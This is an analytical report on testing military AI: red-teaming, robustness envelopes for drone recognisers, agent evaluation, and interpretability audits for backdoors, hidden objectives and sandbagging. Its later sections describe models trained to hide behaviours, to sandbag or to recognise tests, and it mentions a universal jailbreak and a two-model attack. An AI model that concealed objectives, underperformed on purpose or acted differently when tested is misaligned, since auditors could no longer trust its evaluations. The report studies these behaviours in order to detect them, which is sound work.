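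Officials disclosed little about the findings and declined to identify the models. Without the number of attempts and the severity of each fault, outsiders cannot calculate a rate from the 800 findings or tell whether any of the three models was fit for use. The pilot may prove more useful as a basis for the test sets the office planned for judging future suppliers and the playbook it planned for other parts of the Pentagon.

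### Who decides what counts as misuse

Everyone would forbid the planning model to betray informants, but the parties disagree about other requests. A supplier may want its model to refuse to select targets for a strike, even though target selection is ordinary work for the officer who asks.

The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), a memorandum of 9 January, supports the officer's position. According to Defense One (2026), the memorandum orders officials to write standard "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. It also rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon followed this in October with guidance for acquisition leaders on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Under such a contract, a model that refuses a lawful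 request is defective, though its supplier may regard the refusal as a safeguard that worked. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon had reached a federal appeals court by October.

The Pentagon wants safeguards against other people's use of AI models. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June that AI companies are responsible for the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). The Pentagon can consistently want these safeguards and also want models to comply with its own requests, but misuse then depends on who is asking and on what authority. A model often cannot tell this from the words of a request, because an officer with a valid order might type the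 same sentence as an officer without one.

Red-teamers cannot score "unlawful use" without a lawyer's help, so the parties need to agree beforehand on a list of concrete forbidden results. They also need a list of requests that the model must fulfil, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Srivastava and colleagues recommend counting both the attacks that get through and the harmless requests that a system blocks. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 requests to the planning model are attempts at misuse, and that the model blocks nine of those and 2 per cent of the legitimate requests. About 20 of its 29 refusals are then mistakes. With that share of refusals wrong, officers will soon press for the safeguard's removal, however well it did against the red team.

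Agreeing on the lists will be harder than scoring them. In Sinha and colleagues' scheme, the host of the exercise sets its scope. A ministry that hosts can therefore leave out any use it wants to keep available, such as lawful surveillance that the supplier opposes, and a supplier that hosts can leave out wrongful refusals.

### When the red team finds nothing

The main objection to red-teaming is that it can reveal faults but cannot show that there are none, since a clean result may reflect the testers' limits as easily as the model's strength. FAR.AI acknowledges that its result for the two strongest models is "not a certificate of safety". AI Frontiers has since mentioned a universal jailbreak that got one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol, to help with cyberattacks.

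Red-teaming can be paired with systematic tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Pentagon keep a repository of benchmarks, set safety thresholds during procurement, and use red-teaming before deployment to cover what the benchmarks miss. When the red team discovered a new kind of failure, a standing test would measure how common it is in each model and after each update. This is sensible and roughly what the Pentagon planned to do with its medical findings.

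The standing test is only as useful as the attacks in it. Dziemian and colleagues tried successful attacks from each model on all the others. Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, but no attack that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A ministry that built its test from attacks on a weak model could therefore pass a strong one without learning anything about it. Fixed attacks also become less useful over time. In the laboratory study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which covered 7,826 harmful requests, one fixed family of attacks almost always failed, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Rerunning old attacks will show whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability, but finding new ones takes fresh attackers, which is why Dziemian and colleagues hope to repeat their competition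 every quarter.

Another response is to assume that somebody will break the model and to limit the consequences. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. If the planning model can open only the files that its user is already cleared to read, an insider who defeats its safeguards gains much less. Engineers can check this access rule by conventional means, and the red team can spend its time looking for ways around it. The rule would not stop planted instructions from making the model omit a report from a summary, because that requires no extra access.

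The objection that testers may miss attacks applies only when a model passes. A model that falls to easy, well-known attacks has failed, whatever else the testers might have missed. FAR.AI has published a minimum standard based on this principle, built from defences that some developers already use, and suggests that governments could require it in procurement. A pass supports a narrower claim, for example that six experienced testers with insiders' accounts spent 200 hours trying to extract an informant's name and failed. The ministry should record that specific claim with its date, because later attackers will have better tools.

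## Testing in conditions the system was not built for

Red-teamers imitate an adversary, but a system can also fail without one when the data it receives in use differ from the data its developers built and tested it on. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. For the drone model, the cause could be snow, a new camera or a change of altitude. For the planning model, it could be a crisis unlike any in its training data.

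### The Air Force and Maven cases

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

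The 90 per cent in the article's title is the program's own confidence in its answers. Simpson gave no figure for the program's accuracy under the original conditions, so his account does not show how far accuracy fell. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, which makes it impossible to tell which change caused the fall.

Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, has had similar trouble with weather. The Kyiv Independent repeats Bloomberg's 2024 figures, according to which soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and only 30 per cent in snow. Military Times attributes the figures to Pentagon data and gives a rate below 30 per cent for adverse conditions in general. A fair comparison would also need the soldiers' score in snow. The figures concern Maven's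 target recognition, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes from the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the project. They are also more than two years old, and today's models may well do better.

In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a reporter who has written a book on Maven, recounts that the programme's algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in early 2022. American staff gathered more satellite images, including some of the long column of tanks approaching Kyiv, and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight. The results improved, but the staff learned of the weakness only after the war in Ukraine had started.

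### Dividing the conditions into cells

A condition-by-condition evaluation would look for such weaknesses earlier. The buyer lists the conditions in which it expects to use the system. Testers divide these into cells, each a combination of conditions such as snow, forest, an infrared camera and camouflage netting. They test the system in each cell and compare its score with a minimum. The buyer then publishes the operating envelope, the set of conditions in which the system performed acceptably.

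The number of combinations of conditions to test grows quickly. Five kinds of weather, six of terrain, three sensors and four kinds of enemy deception make 360. If each combination needs the 14 trials that would support a claim of 80 per cent recall, the testers need 5,040 images, and the model must not miss a vehicle in any of them.

Testers can save effort by choosing cells that cover every pair of conditions at least once, such as each kind of weather with each terrain and each sensor with each deception. In this example, 30 well-chosen cells are enough. This method assumes that failures arise from one or two conditions at a time. A recogniser might cope with snow in forest, netting in forest and netting in snow, but still fail when all three occur together. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out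 that nobody has validated this assumption for AI agents. Testers should therefore add back the combinations that planners expect most often or fear most.

Testing also leaves gaps between the conditions it covers. An engineer who has tested an ordinary machine at 0°C and 20°C can infer something about how it will perform at 10°C. The Department of Defense explains that machine learning lacks the theory to justify this kind of interpolation. A recogniser that passes in light snow and heavy snow might still fail in moderate snow, so some of the test images should come from random points within the operating envelope.

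Getting the images is often harder than choosing the cells. Developers of self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from any angle. Armed forces have plenty of overhead footage but, according to the article on the Air Force test, few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with synthetic images generated from real ones. This is reasonable for training but riskier for testing, because a model trained on artificial snow from one generator will probably do well on more snow from the same generator.

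Physical replicas are another source. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), calls for enough movable replicas of each enemy vehicle, with the right reflectivity and coatings and the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. Testers could then photograph the same replica with and without its netting to measure the effect of the netting alone.

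The minimum can vary by setting. Manson reports an argument that armed forces would accept more recognition errors in a war at sea, where there are few civilians, than in a city. A buyer could set a much stricter limit on mislabelled buses for the urban cells than for the maritime ones. The contract has to state these minimums because US software-acquisition rules leave a gap on acceptance criteria.

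A useful operating envelope distinguishes conditions in which the system failed from conditions nobody tested. A commander should normally treat both as out of bounds, but in an emergency it may be better to risk an untested condition than one in which the system is known to have failed. The envelope should also specify the software version and the sensor, since a change in either can make the envelope obsolete. Even a very detailed envelope covers only part of robustness as NSPM-11 defines it, because the definition includes unintended conditions and the envelope lists only intended ones.

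### How the mix of conditions changes the score

If a recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time in clear desert and 40 per cent of the time in snow or smoke, its average accuracy depends on how often each condition occurs.

| | Clear desert | Snow or smoke | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in each condition | 95% | 40% | |
| Share of the tests | 90% | 10% | 89.5% |
| Share of actual use | 40% | 60% | 62% |

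A model that scores 95 per cent on ordinary images and 40 per cent on images that show snow or smoke will average 89.5 per cent if a tenth of the images show snow or smoke (0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 40), and 62 per cent if six-tenths do (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 40). The model is the same in both cases and nobody has falsified anything, but a buyer who sees only the 89.5 per cent cannot predict the 62. With the two separate scores, a commander can work out the average for any mission. It falls by 5.5 points for each additional tenth of the images that show snow or smoke, and drops below 80 per cent once they make up more than about 27 per cent of the total.

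Correcting a test score in this way is called reweighting. Testers weight each result by its condition's share in the field divided by that condition's share in the test. Here a desert image counts for 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and an image with snow or smoke counts for 0.6/0.1, or 6. If conditions don't fall into separate categories, testers can train a second model to distinguish test images from field images, and use its output to estimate how much more common each kind of image is in the field. This works even if nobody has labeled the field images.

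Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because a few results carry most of the weight. If the test used 2,000 images, 200 of them with snow or smoke, the 89.5 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.1 points at 95 per cent confidence, while the reweighted 62 per cent has a margin of about 4.1 points. If half the images had shown snow or smoke, that second margin would have been 1.9 points. Testers who don't yet know where a system will be used should therefore include a larger share of difficult images than they expect it to meet.

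The method also assumes that accuracy within each condition stays the same. If the smoke in the test came from burning oil and the smoke in battle comes from a purpose-made screen, the 40 per cent may be wrong. If the test included no smoke at all, the weight would require division by zero, and no other calculation could make up for the missing images.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

A buyer might hope for a guarantee that covers conditions without labelled test data. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved one for models that give yes-or-no answers, such as whether a vehicle is armoured. In words, the error in the new conditions is at most the error in the old conditions, plus a measure of how different the two sets of data are, plus the error that remains even for the best single model for both. In symbols:

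ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ

The model h has an error rate of ε_S(h) on the old or "source" data D_S, and ε_T(h) on the new or "target" data D_T. H is the set of all models the developer's method could have produced. Any two models in H disagree at some rate on the old data and at some rate on the new data, and half of the distance d_HΔH is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the smallest total of old and new error that any one model in H achieves.

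If the recogniser's task is treated as a yes-or-no question, the bound is too loose to help a buyer. The recogniser's error in clear desert is 0.05. A large neural network can easily distinguish a snowy image from a desert one, so H will contain two models that agree on every desert image and disagree on almost every snowy one. Half the distance is then close to 1, and the bound is about 1.05 plus λ. Since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound does not limit the error on snowy images, which is actually 60 per cent.

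The distance is so large because the bound has to hold for the worst pair of models in H, however unlikely the developer was to produce them. A smaller H would reduce the distance, but simpler models usually make more errors. When testers estimate the distance from a limited sample, they must also add an allowance that grows with the complexity of H and can be very large for a modern network. Calculating the third term, λ, requires correct labels for the new data, and a tester who had those could measure the model's error directly. A buyer offered this type of guarantee should ask the supplier for the value of every term.

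### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A network can easily distinguish snow from desert, which makes the bound useless but also makes a warning possible. An out-of-envelope detector is software that scores how closely each input resembles the data from the approved conditions and raises an alarm when the score is too low. A drone could then hand the decision to its operator or return to base.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the recogniser's own confidence is low. The Air Force case shows the risk of this approach, since the program that was right about 25 per cent of the time was, in Simpson's words, "confidently wrong". Other detectors compare the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images, or use a separate classifier trained on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar conditions. Such a classifier may recognise snow reliably but miss smoke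 if its examples contained none.

A detector can miss an unfamiliar input or wrongly flag a familiar one. Suppose, with invented rates, that it catches 90 per cent of images with snow or smoke and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clear ones. On the mission where 60 per cent of images show snow or smoke, it flags 560 images out of 1,000. The remaining 440 consist of 380 clear images and 60 difficult ones that it missed. If the recogniser has its usual accuracy on each kind, it is right on 87.5 per cent of those 440, compared with 62 per cent of all 1,000 without the detector. However, the drone now leaves more than half of the images unclassified.

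When only 10 per cent of images show snow or smoke, the same detector flags 135 out of 1,000, and a third of those alarms are false. Lowering the detector's sensitivity would reduce the interruptions, but it would also miss more snow. Requirements for a detector should therefore limit both error rates in each cell, and testers should include conditions that the developer has never seen. Otherwise, a supplier can quote a good result for snow and let the buyer assume it holds for smoke.

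### What the Pentagon's test offices offer

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has published a test framework in four parts. One covers AI models by themselves. Another covers systems integration, which checks that the model works within a larger system and that the whole is reliable, secure and compatible with other equipment. A third covers the people who use the system. The last is operational testing, which judges whether the system is effective, suitable and survivable.

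For the drone, a model test would measure accuracy in each cell. An integration test might reveal that the onboard camera compresses images in a way not found in the training data. A test with operators would show whether they respond to the detector's alarms, and an operational test would try everything together on a range with smoke. Testing in this order also helps to locate the cause of a failure, which Simpson's test could not do. The office has a shared software programme, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, for testing models and making the results reproducible.

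The CDAO presents the parts of the framework as guides to what to consider in a test strategy. They are useful as a checklist, but they become assurance requirements only if a contract or an order makes them binding. The office described the framework as a first step, with more detailed guidance to follow.

Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office is now called the Super Intelligence Office and that its redesigned website no longer gives basic details of its priorities and structure. Its head, Cameron Stanley, said existing programmes would continue without interruption.

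For weapons, DOT&E has more influence over what testers do. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) accepts that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". It recommends planning trials statistically, so that each one yields as much information as possible, and adding simulations that testers have checked against physical tests. It also recommends using data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's tests and early operations. More data would shrink the margins of error, but only if every record includes the conditions of the test or operation. Otherwise thousands of contractor trials in easy conditions will hide a few failures in snow.

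In its chapter on resources, DOT&E asks for a credible synthetic range on which to test autonomous systems, and for staff with the software and data skills to quantify the performance and risk of AI. It also plans to study the effect of recent cuts to the testing workforce. Simulations of the enemy are scarce too, and a cell labelled "enemy deception" means little if the testers have no good model of the enemy. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence services had validated.

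### Language models and agents

The planning model is harder to test in this way because there is no natural list of the conditions that affect it. Weather and terrain matter, but so do the wording of a question, the documents it reads and its own earlier actions. Its failures can also be hard to see. After an Air Force experiment in which AI proposed courses of action, a general reported subtle errors, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in particular weather (Breaking Defense, 2025). In an example from The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the AI matched a target with an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud cover. A test that checked only whether the plan was complete and well written would have missed this error.

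Testing becomes harder when a language model works as an agent and chooses its own sources over many steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a programme to have agents scan intelligence and present options to commanders, and promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods can provide such testing. They collected 240 documented test practices, mostly from American, British and NATO sources, identified eight assumptions behind them, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

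One assumption of conventional testing is that testers can sort situations into classes and let a few examples represent each class. The paper describes an agent that reassigns military units. In one case, the agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. In another, an hour before an attack, it proposes moving the unit that screens the main attacking force. A conventional test design might treat both as "unit reassignment" and test only one. If testers chose the maintenance case, they would learn nothing about the proposal that leaves the main force exposed.

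Agents also select part of their own input. If an agent consults different sources when the weather in the scenario changes, testers cannot easily tell whether the weather or the sources caused a worse plan. Small errors can also build up. If an agent needs 50 steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently, it completes the task without error about 61 per cent of the time. If unfamiliar conditions reduce the rate per step to 97 per cent, the figure falls to 22 per cent. Real steps are not independent, because an early mistake changes what follows and an agent sometimes corrects itself, but the calculation shows why a small drop in accuracy per step can matter so much.

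Memory creates a less familiar problem, because an agent that keeps notes between sessions can change its behaviour without a software update. In another of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of nearby ships and hands it from one watch to the next. The picture includes both observations and the agent's own inferences, and the incoming officer cannot tell them apart. A surprise inspection that compared the program's files with the approved version would find no difference.

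Richard and colleagues argue that broad claims about such systems have too little support, but that narrower ones could be defended once the methods mature. The buyer can approve an agent for one role in one setting, such as comparing resupply plans without authority to issue orders. This approach borrows from self-driving cars, whose developers specify the roads, speeds and weather a car can handle. The comparison is imperfect because roads are fairly stable, while an enemy works to make a battlefield unpredictable.

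Testers can then judge every step the agent took as well as its final answer, looking for wrong tools, skipped checks and irreversible actions. Using another AI model as the judge makes this practical, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which no such judge performed well on every type of task. In other work they cite, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the judges' false-positive rates rose by up to 90 per cent. AI judges are therefore better at finding cases for a person to review than at certifying a system.

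To detect drift, testers first have to know how much an agent varies when nothing has changed. They run the same task repeatedly with the same model, tools and starting memory, and record the spread of results. Only a change larger than that spread counts as evidence of drift. After fielding, they can keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it a sample of the fielded agent's real inputs, and compare how the two respond. This would reveal effects of accumulated memory that comparing files would miss.

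Agents that will work as a team need to be tested together. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in which an attacker got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, although each model alone complied less than 3 per cent of the time. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a military planning system, but it shows that models that pass safety tests separately can still be unsafe when combined.

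The evidence behind this analysis is mostly indirect, because Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from the properties of agents and ran no tests of their own. They also acknowledge that classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. Their scepticism about broad claims still seems justified, because a supplier who makes one should have to show why the tested conditions resemble the real ones.

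### An enemy who adapts

An enemy can read or guess any list of conditions and create one that is not on it. Camouflage, unlike snow, becomes more confusing after a recogniser has learned to deal with it, because the enemy adapts it. An enemy who discovers that drones ignore buses will start making tanks look like buses, so the envelope may be least reliable where it matters most.

Adversarial trials are a partial answer. The buyer gives a team some vehicles and a budget, and lets it deceive the drone in any way it can. If the team succeeds with a cheap method, that method becomes a new cell, and testers measure how often it works against each version of the model. As with any red-teaming, the enemy may think of something the team did not. But the trial at least removes the easy deceptions, and its cost gives some idea of how much effort the enemy would need.

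The buyer can also make the system less dependent on recognition. Manson describes an idea for a war in the Pacific in which commanders would declare an area of sea hostile after giving civilian ships time to leave. An algorithm would then only need to detect that something was there, which is harder to prevent than correct identification. But it could then attack friendly vessels, or civilians who never received the warning. The buyer can also keep the final decision with a person, as every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it did. This works while the operator has a connection and a clear picture, but jamming can cut the link, and a good decoy can fool a person too.

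Engineers can enforce limits on software agents directly. Richard and colleagues describe programs that check each proposed action against fixed rules before it takes effect. The planning model might suggest any reassignment, but a rule could block an order to move a screening force without an officer's approval. Such a rule works even if the bad suggestion resulted from a deception that nobody had listed. Its weakness is that someone must translate a commander's intention into a rule precise enough for a computer to apply.

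Retesting in the field deals with the remaining changes. Maven's overnight retraining in 2022 shows that developers can respond quickly, but testers would then have to rerun every cell and add images of the enemy's latest camouflage before the new version flew. A detector can help by picking out unfamiliar images for people to label first. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls for iterative evaluation as the abilities of autonomous systems grow.

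The envelope also needs an expiry date. Richard and colleagues recommend stating when each piece of evidence stops being valid and who is responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An entry for camouflage might lapse after 30 days, or at the first report of a new type of netting, until a named officer renews it based on new tests. This works only if it is clear who has that job. Vincent reports that in November 2026, Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was directing the Maven Smart System.

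## Interpretability audits

Surprise retests, red teams and adversarial trials examine only a system's outputs, so they can find a fault only if a test happens to trigger it. Suppose one particular pair of words triggers a backdoor in the planning model, which has a vocabulary of 30,000 words. Testers would have 900 million ordered pairs to try, which would take about 28 years at one per second. The trigger could also be a whole sentence, which would leave far more possibilities to test.

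An unintended objective can stay hidden without any trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to give only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and to behave normally with everyone else. A planning model that flattered only generals would likewise pass every test in which the testers posed as junior staff.

An interpretability audit examines the model's internal workings as well. A neural network passes its input through layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, which depends on the input and the model's weights. A model can respond differently to a trigger, or to a reader's rank, only if some of its activations also differ. Auditors who hold the weights can look for that difference, and can change the activations to see how the model's output is affected.

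### The steps of an audit

Suppose a ministry suspects that its planning model favours whatever plan the reader already prefers. The auditors first obtain the weights, if the contract allows it, and check that the files match the approved version. A copy from before the supplier's last round of training is also useful for comparison. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original to find the neurons behind the new behaviour.

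The auditors then train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations instead of text. They write several hundred pairs of requests that differ only in whether the officer has stated a preference, and record the activations at one layer. The simplest kind of probe needs only the average activations of each group:

w = μ₁ − μ₀, score = w · h

μ₁ is the average activations when the officer has stated a preference, μ₀ is the average when the officer has not, and h is the set of activations for a new request. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With two neurons and averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1), w is (2, 0). A new request with activations (2.8, 5) scores 5.6, much closer to the first group's average score of 6 than to the second group's 2. Real layers have thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

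A successful probe shows that the model represents the officer's preference, as any competent assistant should, but not that the preference affects how the model ranks plans. It also finds only what the auditors thought to look for. To search more widely, they can extract features, which are patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. The auditors label each feature after reading the passages that activate it most strongly. If a feature labelled "agreeing with a superior" becomes active while the model compares plans, they can hypothesise that the model ranks a plan higher because the reader has endorsed it.

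They can check this by steering, which means altering the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the feature's direction, and α sets how far to push along it. A negative α weakens the feature. If the ranking then stops following the officer's preference and the model's other work is unaffected, the result supports the hypothesis. The auditors should also push equally far in a random direction, because any large disturbance might change a ranking.

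Steering can create false evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often confessed to faults they did not have. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that common methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. Auditors should therefore run the same analysis on a model they know does not have the suspected fault and check whether it gives a similar result.

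The final report should give the hypothesis, the evidence and a probability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute that set a demanding standard. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 per cent to every model that was sandbagging and no more than 50 per cent to any model that was not. A referee also had to rate the evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility.

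### Searching for planted backdoors

The largest public body of evidence on backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports its results. Government evaluators trained large collections of models, planted backdoors in some, and kept the test models secret. Research teams submitted detection software, which the evaluators ran on isolated machines, so nobody could adjust a detector after seeing the models.

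Most detectors used one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when auditors have clean and backdoored examples to compare, but the traces become too faint in large models. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably produces a wrong answer. It takes more computing power but was arguably more successful, particularly as the models grew.

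One inversion tool, ODSCAN, inspects object detectors, which are close relatives of the drone model. Its developers tested it on 594 models, 304 of them clean, and it classified 94 per cent correctly, compared with 61 per cent for tools adapted from simpler image models. ODSCAN took a few minutes per model, while some older scanners took 50 hours.

For language models, another tool searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. It tries each word as a possible beginning and checks whether the model continues with suspiciously high certainty. In TrojAI's tests on models with seven billion weights, this tool got a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. However, every backdoor in that test worked more than 95 per cent of the time. The evaluators later ran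 the four best detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied widely and in the worst case were close to guessing.

The evaluators also tried tools used in general audits. Probes detected when a backdoor was active, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.993 at the best layer, but the evaluators had trained them on examples containing the trigger, which a buyer would not have. The evaluators tested sparse autoencoders, which do not need such examples, on a small language model with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". They extracted 16,384 features at each of 12 layers but could not show that any of them represented the backdoor.

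The search was harder because some clean models had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts produced weaknesses that looked like planted triggers. Such false alarms are still useful to a military buyer. If a certain pattern makes the drone model mistake a tank for a bus, the enemy can exploit it whether or not anyone planted it.

### Searching for hidden objectives

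An auditor searching for a hidden objective has less idea what to expect than one searching for a backdoor, because objectives are more varied. In 2025 Anthropic held a blind auditing game in which human teams searched a model for an objective that researchers had planted and trained it to conceal. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways that the people who set the score did not intend. Three of the four teams found it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. With so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 19 to 99 per cent. The teams could not repeat the game, because they now knew the answer.

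Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so that they could repeat the exercise as often as they liked. They trained 56 copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

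The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs using only ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without reading the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many text fragments for the audited model to continue. Tools that read or altered the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest quarter of the models, but did slightly worse than chat on the models trained most thoroughly against confession. On the hardest quarter, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

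The agent was part of the problem. One model cheated on programming tasks, and its features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so a stronger one might make better use of the same clues. The tools have also improved. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe activations in plain English and another to rebuild the activations from the description. Agents with this tool did better on an auditing benchmark than agents without it, even when they had no access to the audited model's training data.

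All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behavior, so the benchmark cannot show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. Taylor and colleagues included models with nothing hidden in an auditing game about sandbagging, in which a model conceals an ability during tests. Sandbagging might, for example, lead a ministry to put weak safeguards on a planning model because it had seemed bad at planning cyberattacks. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and gave some of the five harmless quirks to mislead the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging. After 80 more hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

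Probes correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers across many tests, but the quirks also triggered them. Retraining was more useful. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method removed sandbagging more reliably than it identified which models were doing it. That could be enough for a ministry that only wants to know what a model can do. The game had one team of auditors and opponents who were trying hard to fool them, so it provides little evidence of how often audits would fail on ordinary models.

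### Test awareness

Test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, can undermine any evidence based on the model's behaviour. Researchers can measure it by showing a model a mixture of tests and real conversations and asking which is which. They can also compare its behaviour on matched tasks that differ in how much they look like tests, or count how often it mentions being tested in the reasoning that many models write before answering.

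Models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how they solve problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. The finding comes from the model's system card, the developer's description of its tests and risks. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

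Auditors can also check a model's activations for signs that it represents its situation as a test. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their tool in its audit and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test although the model had not mentioned one. They confirmed these findings with other methods. Counting only the cases in which the model mentioned a test in its written reasoning would have given too low a total.

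Even a rough measure of test awareness helps a buyer decide how far to trust a passed test. Suppose the planning model completes 299 trials without a failure, which would normally support a claim of less than one failure in 100. If it recognised 80 per cent of them as tests, and a cautious assessor ignores those, only about 60 trials remain, enough to support a claim of less than about one failure in 20. To restore the original claim, the testers would need about 1,500 trials, and the trials the model did not recognise as tests would still have to resemble real use.

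Steering allows a more direct check, because researchers can turn down the model's internal signal for "this is a test" and run the test again. Hua and colleagues (2025), cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, steered test-aware models to act as they would in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planning model names an informant in 1 per cent of ordinary trials and in 6 per cent when the signal is suppressed. The lower rate then depended partly on the model recognising the test, unless steering damaged the model in some other way. If an equally strong push in a random direction leaves the rate at 1 per cent, damage is a less likely explanation, and the ministry should plan for a rate of 6 per cent. If suppressing the signal makes no difference, the ordinary result is more credible, provided that the auditors found the right signal.

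### Whether anyone can read single neurons

How much auditors can learn from a model's internals depends on how readable those internals are, a question researchers debated for much of late 2026. The field began by studying neurons one at a time, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, was that a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each one. Sparse autoencoders became popular as a way to separate those concepts.

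Doubts about this were growing by January 2026, when *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's calculations as compactly as sparse autoencoders do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further. Cammarata helped to establish the older view, which he now thinks was a misreading. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of neurons. He calls the new claim a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the figures depend on the thresholds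 chosen.

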